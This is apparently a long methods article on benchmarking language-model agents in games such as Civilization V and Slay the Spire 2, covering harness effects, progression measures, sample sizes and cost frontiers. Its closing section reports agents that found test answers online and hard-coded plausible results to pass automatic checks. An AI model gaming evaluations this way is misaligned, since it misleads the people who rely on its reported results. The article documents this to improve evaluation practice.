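In Civilization V, the game score predicts the winner fairly well overall, but it does so well only when the winner wins by conquest. Players who win through science, culture or diplomacy often do not have the highest score, and the score can be a wrong predictor even near the end of the game. This weakness differs from the scoreboard traps that Liu and colleagues found in Freeciv, where the score was also the final result.

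The neural network's log-loss advantage over the score shrinks from 0.031 to 0.019 on the other kind of game. An evaluator who adds a new kind of agent should therefore retest the estimate before relying on it.

The second test checked whether the estimates depend on sensible features. In the simple regression, being behind in technologies and policies lowers a player's estimated chances and having a large share of the total score raises them, as expected. Military features matter surprisingly little, even in games won by conquest. The researchers suggest that this is because the score already reflects military strength, and because data from a single turn cannot show how a campaign is going.

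For the third test, they compared seven ways of making the estimate, including the game score. The resulting player rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.925. This is the weakest of the three tests because the programs were trained on the same games and mostly the same features. If those features leave out something important, such as the course of a war, none of the programs will account for it.

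### What win counts hide

No language model was reliably better than the built-in AI, which has a rating of 1500. Four combinations of model and set-up came within 10 points of it. The null player was rated 1339, which gives it a 28 percent chance of doing better than the built-in AI in a given game. All the language models did better than the null player, so their decisions helped.

The effect of the summaries differed greatly between models. The costs in this table cover one player's share of one game, including the summaries and without any discount for cached input.

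| Model | Games per set-up | Rating, Simple | Rating, Briefed | Cost, Simple | Cost, Briefed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 167 | 1436 | 1503 | $8.18 | $6.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 76 | 1421 | 1496 | $8.22 | $7.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 1497 | 1398 | $51.52 | $36.36 |

The summaries reduced the cost for Kimi, Qwen and Sonnet. They improved play for Kimi and Qwen but made it worse for Sonnet. These changes in play were between 42 and 61 percent of the distance from the null player to the built-in AI. Sonnet looks clearly better than Kimi with the Simple set-up and clearly worse with the Briefed set-up, so a ranking of models from either set-up alone would be misleading.

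The study does not establish why Sonnet did worse. A weaker model wrote the summaries, and it may have left out details that Sonnet could have used better than it could. With summaries, Sonnet also followed a narrower strategy, spending 78 percent of game time pursuing a science victory, up from 65 percent. Both versions of Sonnet played in the same games and usually pursued the same victory, so they also hindered each other.

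The turn-by-turn estimates also show when a model changes its plan. Most models switched to a different kind of victory two to six times per game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in AI. They usually switched when their estimated chance of winning was below 12.5 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks for the researchers' view that models react to trouble instead of planning ahead. When one or two players lead a game, most of the others are below 12.5 percent most of the time, so even switches made at random would usually happen below that level. A fair test would compare the share of switches each model made below 12.5 percent with the share of all turns it spent there.

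Models did not always pursue the type of victory that seemed to suit them best. In the Simple set-up, MiniMax M2.5 mostly pursued culture, but its rating was highest in games where it mainly pursued diplomacy. There were only 15 such games, and the model may have turned to diplomacy when its position already favoured a diplomatic victory.

### How many games the ratings needed

The larger sample in the April study shows how ratings settle as games accumulate. Qwen's rating in the Simple set-up started at about 1550, above the built-in AI's, after a few strong early games. It fell to about 1450 after 20 games and to about 1425 after 50 to 60. Kimi's rating in the same set-up fluctuated until about its fortieth game. Sonnet's settled near the built-in AI's level within 20 games.

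No model in the September test had more than eight runs, which might be too few for a stable ranking even with a good estimate of progress. 23 games would also be very little data for training such an estimate. The test does allow a close look at complete games in which the agent makes every decision itself. The April test cannot show whether a model would remember to check on France or move its settlers safely, because its harness and the built-in AI handle both.

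The 307 April games cost $10,497 at March 2026 prices, or about $6 per language-model player per game. The cost was this low because the built-in AI handled the units for free and most of the models were cheap. A full game can cost far more when an expensive model controls everything. ClashAI reports spending $1,200 on a single Freeciv match with Claude Opus 4.6.

Sonnet played the fewest games in the April study because of its price, and the researchers warn that its ratings may not have settled. Increasing both of its set-ups from 28 to 60 games would have cost about $2,800 more, over a quarter of the study's total cost.

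## Slay the Spire 2 and the effect of difficulty and harness

In Civilization V, Kimi and Sonnet swapped ranks when another model summarised the game for them, so each ranking reflected the setup as well as the models. Slay the Spire 2, released in March 2026, makes such effects easier to study because its runs are shorter. It also has eleven difficulty levels, from Ascension 0 to 10. As in the first game, each of the three acts ends in a boss fight. The first two bosses are on floors 17 and 33, and a won game at the lowest difficulty ends on floor 48.

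### A memory of fixed size

*AgenticSTS* tests a harness that never shows the model a transcript of its earlier decisions. For each decision, the harness builds a new message from up to five parts: general instructions, the current position with the allowed actions, the rules for the cards and enemies involved, summaries of earlier runs, and *skills*, which are short pieces of advice included only in matching situations, such as a particular boss fight. Short notes carry the agent's plans from one decision to the next. The message stays at about 5,000 tokens however long the run lasts. Fixed rules or a cheaper model handle around 500 routine choices per run, leaving the main model a median of 67 decisions.

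The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro play one character, the Silent, at Ascension 0, with ten runs in each of five conditions. Since every win counts as floor 48, the published averages also show where the lost runs ended:

mean floor of lost runs = (10 × mean floor − 48 × wins) ÷ losses

| Condition | Wins | Mean floor | Mean floor of lost runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced prompt | 3 of 10 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
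| Full prompt | 4 of 10 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people | 6 of 10 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| Full prompt, skills filled in from templates | 6 of 10 | 43.4 | 36.5 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people, summaries of earlier runs | 6 of 10 | 42.2 | 33.5 |

Runs with the full prompt produced one more win than runs with the reduced prompt but reached a lower mean floor, because the losing runs ended earlier. With ten runs each, neither difference is strong evidence that one prompt is better. Even the difference between three wins and six could easily be luck (p = 0.37), so the skills look promising but need to be tested in more runs. Adding summaries of earlier runs did not increase the number of wins.

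### Why floors are an uneven scale

A floor may hold a shop, an ordinary fight or a boss, and the last boss's floor is much harder to get past than an ordinary one. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie trained small neural networks to play the game. At Ascension 0, the last boss accounted for 7 percent of one early network's decisions but 59 percent of its losses.

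Many runs end at a boss, so the average can fall on a floor where hardly any run ended. In *DemoEvolve*, Che, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness on six new seeds. The runs averaged 18.17 floors, just past the first boss, but only one of them beat that boss. The other five ended on floor 17 or below. Since the six runs totalled 109 floors, the sixth must have reached at least floor 24 (109 − 5 × 17).

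An agent can also get far without being close to a win. *AlphaDefect*, which describes another neural network for the game, reports results for a version that was trained further without being told which cards, relics and enemies it was seeing. That version reached the third act in 31 percent of 1,000 test runs but won none, while the normal version won 57 percent. The paper also notes that taking more cards often helps a player survive the next fights but weakens the deck for the final bosses. An agent that tends to take more cards would therefore look better when measured by floors reached than by wins.

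Once an agent wins often, its mean floor has little room to rise:

mean floor = win rate × 48 + (1 − win rate) × mean floor of lost runs

If a win counts as floor 48 and lost runs end on floor 36 on average, an agent that wins 80 percent of its games averages 45.6 floors and one that wins 90 percent averages 46.8. The first agent loses twice as often, but its average is only 1.2 floors lower. A loss to the last boss is also recorded at the same floor as a win.

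The floor reached is most useful as a measure when no agent wins. Chen and Xie had two language models play at Ascension 10 through the same text interface. GPT-6 Astra lost all 11 of its games and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost all 12, but Astra reached floor 34.5 on average and DeepSeek 12.4. Because the two models did not finish the same set of seeds, the researchers compared each with their own network on the seeds it had played. Astra got about 2 floors further than the network, and DeepSeek fell 14 floors short of it. The network won one of the 11 games that Astra lost, so floors and wins rank those two in opposite orders, and 11 games are too few to say which is better.

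### The same model in a better harness

Che and colleagues kept the playing model, GPT-5.4, unchanged and had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrite the harness. Over ten rounds, Opus read the logs of earlier runs, proposed new code and tested it on three seeds. In one condition it could also search the web, and in another it could study nine human playthroughs. The researchers then tested the best harness from each condition three times on each of two new seeds, always with the Ironclad at Ascension 0.

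| Harness | Mean floor | Runs that beat the first boss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.17 | 1 of 6 |
| Rewritten from the agent's logs | 23.17 | 3 of 6 |
| Rewritten with web search | 24.83 | 3 of 6 |
| Rewritten with human playthroughs | 28.83 | 6 of 6 |

The agent usually failed to beat the first boss, but with the best harness it beat that boss every time and then got most of the way to the second. Che and colleagues count beating the first boss as success, so their 100 percent success rate is far from a 100 percent win rate.

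Advice from the playthroughs was not enough by itself. When the researchers added summaries of the same nine playthroughs to the original prompt, the agent averaged 18.17 floors with one kind of summary and 14.67 with another. The rewritten code probably helped by giving the model the right advice at the right moment.

The better agent also uses more model calls and tokens per run because it survives longer. Runs that beat the first boss took a median of 334 model calls and 3.4 million input tokens, compared with 160 calls and 1.6 million tokens for the others. Both groups used about 10,000 input tokens per call.

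The same study shows that a harness can appear to improve by luck. In Balatro, one rewritten harness raised the average from 17.00 to 19.33 rounds on the seeds used for development. Its new feature was a warning about a certain boss, but a programming error kept the warning out of all 517 requests that the researchers checked. On new seeds, this harness did slightly worse than the original. The Slay the Spire 2 result is more convincing because it held on new seeds. Over all five seeds, the gain was 10.5 floors, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6.5 to 14.7. The researchers did the rewriting only once per condition, and the interval does not cover the chance that a second rewrite would do worse.

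### Raising the difficulty

Chen and Xie tested the same five networks, one per character, at several difficulty levels. The networks for the Ironclad and the Silent can stand in for a stronger and a weaker agent. The last column estimates how many games each would have to play before the gap between them is twice its standard error:

games = 4 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ (p − q)²

where *p* and *q* are the two win rates.

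| Ascension | Mean of five networks | Ironclad | Silent | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 89.8% | 67.6% | 25 |
| 4 | 71.5% | 88.3% | 54.3% | 12 |
| 8 | 51.8% | 72.3% | 36.1% | 13 |
| 9 | 22.8% | 39.3% | 12.3% | 19 |
| 10 | 8.1% | 15.6% | 2.4% | 36 |

Both networks win most of their games at Ascension 0 and lose most of them at Ascension 10. It takes the fewest games to tell them apart at the middle levels. Raising the difficulty therefore helps to show differences when both networks win most games, but raising it too far hides those differences again because both lose most games. Difficulty also rises unevenly between levels. Ascension 10 adds a second final boss straight after the first, and the average win rate drops by almost two thirds.

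*AgenticSTS* also let its agent climb the Ascension levels, moving up after each win and trying again after each loss. Agents that updated their memory between runs reached and attempted Ascension 6 to 8, while those that did not stopped at 2 to 4. The level reached depends heavily on the number of attempts, since an agent that wins one game in ten will still move up a level every ten games on average, and the number of attempts differed between the agents.

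### AlphaDefect and strong human players

*AlphaDefect* is not a language model. Its developers trained a separate neural network for each of six characters by trial and error, over 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions per character. The network gives every legal action a score and picks the highest. In the hardest fights, it can also search ahead by simulating possible continuations. (The 14 percent win rate with the Ironclad in the original game belongs to a different, older program that the AlphaDefect paper cites.)

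These are win rates at Ascension 10. The game versions and seeds differ, so small gaps mean little.

| Player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaDefect without search | 62–77% |
| AlphaDefect with search | 68–80% |
| Best language model in Epoch AI's SpireClimb test | 35% |
| Chen and Xie's networks | 8% |
| Runs uploaded by human players | 11–20% |

The uploaded runs come from players of all levels. Among players who uploaded at least 20 runs with a character, only 1 to 5 percent won 80 percent or more of them. The best players reportedly win at least 80 percent, so AlphaDefect is close to them but probably not ahead.

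AlphaDefect's skill is narrow. When the developers used the network for the Fool to play another character, the Necrobinder, it lost all 192 runs and reached floor 17 on average, where the first boss is. A language model that has never trained on the game faces a quite different task. But AlphaDefect's results show that bad luck cannot explain most of the language models' losses at Ascension 10, because a player without access to hidden information can win up to four games in five.

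### Separating the model from the harness

*AgenticSTS* runs several models in the same harness. Its skills and summaries came from Gemini's games, and it also gives them to two other models. It scores a win as 100 and any other game as the floor reached plus about 17 points for each boss beaten.

| Model | Reduced prompt | With skills and summaries | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4 | 82.1 | 10 |
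| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 33.8 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 14.6 | 26.9 | 5 |

The models rank in the same order in both conditions, which is decent evidence that Gemini is the best of the three at this game. The additions seem to help Gemini and Qwen and hurt DeepSeek, but with only five runs, these differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, evaluators can't correct for the harness by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

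The other approach is to run one model in several harnesses. The same researchers tested Gemini in two public harnesses, STS2MCP and CharTyr, which send the model a growing transcript. Gemini lost all five games in each, reaching mean floors of 17.6 in STS2MCP and 5.6 in CharTyr. Late in a run, a single STS2MCP request reached as many as 500,000 tokens. The *AgenticSTS* harness used about 500,000 tokens for the main decisions of a whole run (roughly 100 calls of 5,000 tokens).

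The researchers estimate that the two public harnesses used 66 to 90 times as many uncached tokens per point of score as their own. The estimate for their own harness leaves out the model's replies and the calls to the cheaper model. Even if every action had needed a full call, the gap would be at least sevenfold. This does not show that the transcripts caused the defeats, because the harnesses also differ in other ways. One call in *AgenticSTS* can play several cards, and CharTyr lost many of its early fights through invalid actions. A proper test would add a full transcript to the *AgenticSTS* harness and change nothing else, but the researchers leave this for later.

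GPT-6 Astra's 11 losses raise the same question. Chen and Xie designed that test to distinguish a win rate of 10 percent from one of 34.7 percent, which is evidently Astra's result in SpireClimb. An agent with a true win rate of 34.7 percent would have less than a 1 percent chance of losing 11 games in a row. The harness may well explain the gap between the two results, because in SpireClimb the model plays from screenshots and can read the game's wiki, while Chen and Xie gave it text, no wiki and a 1,200-character notebook. However, Astra also lost eight games that they ran with screenshots and the wiki. They kept no full record of those games, and they note that outsiders cannot check SpireClimb's individual runs either.

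The win rate can also depend on which copy of the game is used. Spire Mentor, a program that searches ahead in fights, won 14.0 percent of its Ascension 10 games in its own developer's copy and 8.8 percent in Chen and Xie's. The developer's copy had wrongly given the player rewards between the two final bosses, which probably explains part of the gap.

Chen and Xie also swapped parts between Spire Mentor and their own network. One program fought the battles, and the other made all remaining decisions, such as choosing cards and routes. These are the wins in 400 games with a character called the Regent:

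| Who builds the deck | Spire Mentor fights | Network fights |
|---|---|---|
| Spire Mentor | 18 | 2 |
| Network | 70 | 55 |

Spire Mentor fights better than the network with either deck, and the best combination uses Spire Mentor's fighting with the network's decks. Comparing only the two original programs would hide this, because Spire Mentor won 18 times and the network won 55. Evaluators can separate the effects of models and harnesses in the same way, by playing every model in every harness on the same seeds.

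### A board game with 21 objectives

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether language models improve with practice at a little-known board game, which they are unlikely to have memorised. The agent explores a wilderness by playing cards and can complete up to 21 objectives, which it has to discover for itself. It plays the same five-day opening of the campaign ten times and may take notes. Its final score is the higher of its scores on the last two playthroughs.

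Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly improved over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

The rate of card loss, a second measure, helps explain why they were stuck. Players lose cards from their deck through *fatigue*, and the day ends when the deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play, so they had about 8 rounds a day to the expert's 15. The agents also tried few different decks, although the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst.

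In August, Epoch AI compared two settings for compaction, in which the harness summarises old history. The table shows how each model's score changed when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's context limit, which is several times higher.

| Model | Percentage points | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
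| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

Switching both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 from one setting to the other would change the gap between them by 5.3 objectives, a quarter of the scale, so using a single setting for every model is not necessarily fair. Epoch AI initially reported each model's better result, which slightly favours models because the higher of two noisy scores is partly luck. Since September it has used 250,000 tokens for all models except the Fable series.

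The July finding no longer holds for newer models. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing an agent's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two to three. Generality Labs, which audited the test, argued that the test's note-taking and compaction setup held the models back. Epoch AI accepts that a more helpful harness might show more learning, but prefers to test how models manage with little help.

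Scores have risen too. In August, Epoch AI still considered completing ten objectives better than any AI's result, and the best human completed all 21. GPT-6 Astra then did better on average than the median human and occasionally matched the best. It had found a way to use one card to avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel, as the best human had. Epoch AI banned the card in September, which made the game harder again, much as a higher Ascension level does in Slay the Spire 2. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, so their older results should still be roughly comparable.

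## Setting up an evaluation

Epoch AI changed a compaction setting and banned a powerful card after publishing results from its board-game test. An evaluator can avoid many such changes by settling the rules before the first paid run. The table shows one possible set of rules for Slay the Spire 2 and for Freeciv.

| Decision | Slay the Spire 2 | Freeciv |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which agent climbs further at Ascension 0? | Which agent builds the stronger civilisation in 60 turns? |
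| Step | One command sent to the game | One command sent to the game |
| Progression | Floor reached, with wins listed separately | Score at turns 30 and 60 |
| Check on progression | How often runs that reach each floor go on to win | The built-in player continues each turn-60 position to turn 120, eight times |
| Valid action | The game accepts the first attempt | The game accepts the first attempt |
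| Retries | Two, then a default move | Two, then a default move |
| End of a run | Defeat, victory or 2,000 steps | Turn 60, elimination or 3,000 steps |
| Baselines | Random moves, a simple script, a person | Ending every turn, the built-in player, a person |

### From the question to a valid action

To compare two models, the evaluator gives both the same harness, but someone choosing an agent for practical use would do better to run each model in the harness that suits it best. The evaluator should also decide how large a difference would matter, because the number of runs needed depends on it.

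Every command counts as a step, including retries and commands sent together in one reply. A default move follows a third rejected command so that the agent can't stall the game.

Evaluators can use games they already have to check whether progression predicts winning. If runs that reach floor 25 win no more often than runs that reach floor 20, the extra five floors are little evidence of a better chance of winning. In Freeciv, evaluators can continue games from turn 60 to turn 120 to see whether the higher score at turn 60 came at the expense of later growth. The prompt should tell the agent that the game runs to turn 120, because an agent that expects it to end at turn 60 would be right to stop investing.

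Readers also need a description of the interface, including its faults. The text interface in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* only lets the agent read the position, choose a numbered action and store a note. The paper reports that some energy icons appear as file paths in the card text.

### Runs that do not finish

A run that reaches the step limit still counts, and its result is the floor the agent had reached. The evaluator should report how many runs ended this way. If a run crashes because the model provider's server failed, the evaluator can repeat it on the same seed, but if the agent caused the crash, the run should count.

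Leaving out a few runs can noticeably change the average. Suppose 18 of 20 runs average 20 floors and the agent causes the other two to crash on floor 4. The average is 20 floors without the crashed runs and 18.4 with them.

Some tests let a defeated agent start again. In GameWorld, Ouyang and colleagues reset the game after a defeat, let the agent use the rest of its 100 actions, and score its best progress, so that one early mistake doesn't ruin a competent run. In a roguelike, however, an agent that dies every 20 steps would get five attempts while a careful one gets only one, so scoring the best attempt would partly reward dying quickly. Limiting each run to one life is simpler and avoids this problem.

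A failed run should not look efficient just because it was short. In *Orak*, 30 percent of the score for the courtroom game Ace Attorney depends on using few steps, so a failed task counts as 50 steps, the maximum, however early the agent failed.

### What to record about each model call

The harness should log the model version, provider, date, and number of new input, cached input and output tokens for each call, including failed calls and retries.

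The same model name can refer to different models, depending on the provider and the date. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace a model without notice and keep its name. Services that pass requests on to several providers may also serve versions with different numerical precision. Alternating runs between agents, instead of finishing one agent before starting the next, makes it less likely that such a change affects only one of them.

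### Baselines

An agent that plays random legal moves shows how far a player can get by luck. In Freeciv, an agent that only ends its turns shows how much credit a measure gives for doing nothing. Comparing the language model with a script of a few rules, such as blocking when the enemy is about to attack and attacking otherwise, shows whether the model adds anything.

Stronger programs can show that a game is winnable. None of the nine language models that Li and colleagues tested won a game of Boulderdash, while olets, a competition-winning search program, won 56 percent of its games. But olets won none of the hand-designed Sokoban levels, where one DeepSeek model won 24 percent, so a program that is a useful baseline for one game may be a poor one for another.

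Programs without model fees can also play enough games to measure their win rate precisely. *AlphaDefect* reports that the zero-search networks won 8 percent of 12,800 test games at Ascension 10. If those games were independent, the margin of error is about half a percentage point.

People should play under the same limits as the agents, as they did in GameWorld. A novice there completed 55.3 percent of the tasks and an expert 77.1 percent, but each figure comes from one postgraduate student, so the figures do not measure how much people vary. *Orak* used three novices, who averaged 52.9 percent of the maximum in Slay the Spire, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 51.9 percent.

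A public average is a weaker comparison. *AgenticSTS* cites the developer's figure of a 16 percent human win rate at the lowest difficulty of Slay the Spire 2, but those players had different experience and did not play under the test's rules.

Testing the same agent twice under two names is also useful, because any difference between the results must come from chance or a fault in the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a null test. In the ten repeats of GameWorld with Qwen models, average progress had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. The two best agents on GameWorld are only 1.3 points apart, so their order could easily change in a rerun.

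### The same seeds for every agent

If all agents play the same seeds, the evaluator can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each seed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison when two models answer the same questions. Pairing may help less in a long game, because two agents on the same seed soon have different decks and take different routes.

Seeds used to develop an agent should not appear in the final test. Che and colleagues held out two seeds, 40 percent of their total, for that test. To check whether the new harness improved results, they shuffled the harness labels among the runs on each seed and counted how often the shuffled labels produced a gain at least as large. With three runs per harness on each of the two new seeds, the labels can be arranged in only 400 ways (20 × 20), so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.005.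 Their reported p < 0.001 must therefore include the development seeds, on which they had selected the harness, and the new seeds alone provide weaker evidence than that p-value suggests.

Several runs on each seed show how much an agent varies from the same start. Those runs share a map and many of the same dangers, so they are not independent. If each seed has the same number of runs, the evaluator can average them first and then calculate

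standard error = standard deviation of the seed averages ÷ √(number of seeds)

Suppose an agent plays four runs on each of five seeds, and its averages for the five seeds are 14, 17, 20, 26 and 33 floors. The overall average is 22 floors, with a standard error of 3.4 and a 95 percent interval of 22 ± 9.4. If runs on the same seed have a standard deviation of 3 floors, treating all 20 runs as independent would give an interval of 22 ± 3.5, which is much too narrow.

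This mistake is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. Miller found that, in one reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for which questions shared a passage tripled the standard error.

For medians and other measures without a simple formula for a confidence interval, the evaluator can estimate one by resampling. A program draws seeds at random with replacement, keeps all the runs on each seed drawn, and recalculates the measure. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. This interval is still unreliable with only five seeds.

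Win rates need confidence intervals too. In *AgenticSTS*, three wins in ten games gave an interval of 10.8 to 60.3 percent, and six wins in ten games gave 31.3 to 83.2 percent.

A few exceptional runs affect the median less than the average. The zero-search paper lists GPT-6.1 Terra's defeats on floors 17, 42, 17 and 14, which have an average of 22.5 and a median of 17. But the median can stay at 17, the first boss's floor, even if the share of runs that beat the boss rises from 10 to 45 percent. Reporting both the average and the median avoids this problem.

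Comparing many agents increases the risk of a false positive. Six agents give 15 pairwise comparisons, and if the tests were independent and each used the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 54 percent. The library *evalci* (2026) can correct for this and calculate intervals for grouped runs.

In a strategy game, results can also depend on the opponent. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) groups its runs by opponent, using a formula from Miller. If the gap between two agents has a standard deviation of 6 points across opponents, a test with only four opponents cannot reliably detect an average gap below about 8 points, however many seeds it uses.

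### How many runs it takes to detect two floors

The usual standard is a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If the agents play different seeds,

runs per agent = 7.85 × (variance of A + variance of B) ÷ difference²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. The four defeats of GPT-6.1 Terra have a standard deviation of about 13 floors. Four games give only a rough estimate, but the figure is plausible. In *Orak*, the standard deviations for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro correspond to roughly 9 to 16 floors in the original game. With a variance of 169 (13²) for each agent, detecting two floors takes 7.85 × 338 ÷ 4, or 664 runs per agent.

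Using the same seeds helps somewhat. Miller's formula for this case is

seeds = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A ÷ *K* + σ²_B ÷ *K*) ÷ difference²

Here ω² is the variance across seeds of the true gap between the agents, σ² is the variance between one agent's runs on the same seed, and *K* is the number of runs per seed. If a third of each agent's variance comes from the seed and the agents' true averages on each seed have a correlation of 0.5, then ω² is about 57 and each σ² is about 112.

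| Runs per seed | Seeds needed | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 552 | 552 |
| 2 | 332 | 664 |
| 4 | 222 | 888 |
| 10 | 156 | 1,560 |

An evaluator learns more from a new seed than from another run on an old one, but needs some repeats to estimate σ², the variance between runs on the same seed. Two runs per seed are a reasonable compromise.

Even 552 runs for each of two agents would take about two months if played one after another, since the median run in *AgenticSTS* took about 80 minutes. At $10 per run, they would cost $11,040.

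Larger differences are much easier to detect. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 6 floors, which the interval in Che and colleagues' study suggests for their weaker agents.

| Difference | SD 13, different seeds | SD 13, same seeds | SD 6, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 floors | 664 | 552 | 142 |
| 5 floors | 107 | 89 | 23 |
| 10 floors | 27 | 23 | 6 |

The smallest numbers are somewhat optimistic because the normal distribution is a poor approximation for so few runs.

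Advice from other fields on how many runs to use can be misleading for games. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that about nine runs per agent are enough to detect an improvement of two percentage points, but each run covers a whole set of coding tasks, so its average varies by only about 1.5 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeats a single coding task 52 times for each pairing it tests. In Slay the Spire 2, 52 runs per agent on different seeds would be enough to detect a difference of about 7 floors.

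Most evaluators should therefore not try to detect a difference of two floors. They could look for a larger difference or test a shorter part of the game. For example, if the software can restore a saved position just before a boss, evaluators can compare agents on that fight alone. Distinguishing a 50 percent chance of winning from a 70 percent chance takes about 91 fights per agent, and each fight is much shorter than a full run.

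### Why more steps are no substitute for more runs

The 2,000 actions in ten runs of 200 steps are not independent samples. A bad card or a lost potion can affect every later fight in the same run, and an agent that misunderstands a command may repeat it until it reaches the step limit.

Suppose the valid-action rate is 98 percent in nine of the ten runs and 18 percent in the last, where the agent got stuck. The average is 90 percent. The standard error would be 0.7 percentage points if all 2,000 actions were independent, but it is 8 points when calculated from the ten per-run rates. The 2,000 actions are therefore about as informative as 14 independent ones (0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.08²).

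The evaluator should calculate one rate per run and use the run as the unit of analysis, or the seed if several runs share one. The median is 98 percent and the average is 90 percent, so the problem is concentrated in a few runs.

### One combined number

A single score lets researchers rank agents on a leaderboard and gives a program that searches for better harnesses a number to maximise. If researchers choose the formula in advance, they also can't later pick whichever measure favours their own agent.

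Li and colleagues combine four measures for their arcade games, each scaled from 0 to 1:

overall score = (meaningful-step ratio + inverted number of steps + reward + win rate) ÷ 4

They chose equal weights to balance different aspects of behaviour and keep the score easy to interpret, and they report that other weights did not make the rankings consistently more robust. They also argue that the measures are not redundant, since no two have a correlation above 0.62. This shows that each measure adds information, but not that all four are equally important. GPT-4o-mini has a higher overall score in Brainman (0.450), where it won no games, than in Camelrace (0.232), where it won 20 percent.

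*Orak* uses unequal weights for Darkest Dungeon, in which four heroes fight through a dungeon while their stress rises:

score = 40 × share of fights won + 30 × share of heroes alive + 30 × (1 − total stress ÷ 800)

The score allots 40 points to progress, 30 to survival and 30 to stress management, a split the paper does not justify. The survival and stress points count only if the party wins every fight, so an agent cannot earn them by keeping its heroes safe without finishing. The researchers count a dead hero as having the maximum stress of 200, which they consider fairer. Each death therefore lowers the score by 7.5 points for survival and up to 7.5 more for stress.

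The choice can decide the winner. Here are three invented agents with progression, valid actions and low cost each scaled from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Progression | Valid actions | Low cost | Equal weights | Weights 50/25/25 | Weights 70/15/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 70 | 75 | 20 | 55.0 | 58.8 | **63.3** |
| Middle | 50 | 90 | 60 | 66.7 | **62.5** | 57.5 |
| Cheap | 20 | 98 | 95 | **71.0** | 58.3 | 43.0 |

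Another problem with scaling from best to worst is that an agent's points depend on which other agents are included. If two agents cost $1 and $5 per run, they get 100 and 0 points for low cost. Adding a third agent that costs $41 per run raises the second agent's points from 0 to 90, although it still costs $5.

*AgenticSTS* checks its combined score by raising and lowering the weight given to a boss by 10 percent. That is a useful minimum, but a wider range would be more convincing. An evaluator who publishes a combined score should list its parts next to it so that readers can apply their own weights.

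### Plotting progress against cost

Plotting each agent's progress against its cost avoids having to assign weights to the two. An agent is *dominated* if another gets at least as far for no more money, and either gets further or costs less. Agents that are not dominated form the *frontier*, and the choice among them depends on the budget.

This plot also makes early deaths easy to recognise, because a short run has both low cost and little progress. Each point needs uncertainty intervals on both axes, since trailing by half a floor is not a good reason to dismiss an agent.

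Kapoor and colleagues drew such plots from 21,730 runs with nine models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier, and the most expensive model was on it in only one test. More reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

A frontier of progress against cost can include mixtures of agents. Suppose one agent averages 10 floors for $2 and another averages 30 floors for $10. Using each for half the runs averages 20 floors for $6. That beats a third agent that averages 18 floors for $6.50, although neither of the first two agents alone is both cheaper and better than the third. Mixing makes sense for someone who plays many games, but not for someone who wants one deep run.

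The frontier can differ depending on whether it is plotted against dollars or tokens, so an evaluator should keep both plots. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the dollar frontier in one of eight tests and on the token frontier in three of eight.

Kapoor and colleagues also found large differences between harnesses. On a web-browsing test, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The agents also used different models, so the harness may explain only part of the difference in cost. A better-controlled comparison used the same models in a general harness and in one built for the task. The specialised harness was more accurate in 20 of 24 cases across two tests, but the general one was usually cheaper.

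### Problems that only the logs show

Even a careful results table may not show that agents cheated or that the harness was broken. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their logs for suspicious behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases, agents had found the answers to a web test online. On other tests, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the automatic checks.

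Some of the faults were in the tests. One customer-service agent's prompt contained actual test examples, and the researchers excluded the agent when they discovered this, after they had paid for its runs. In three tests, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40 percent of the tasks they failed.

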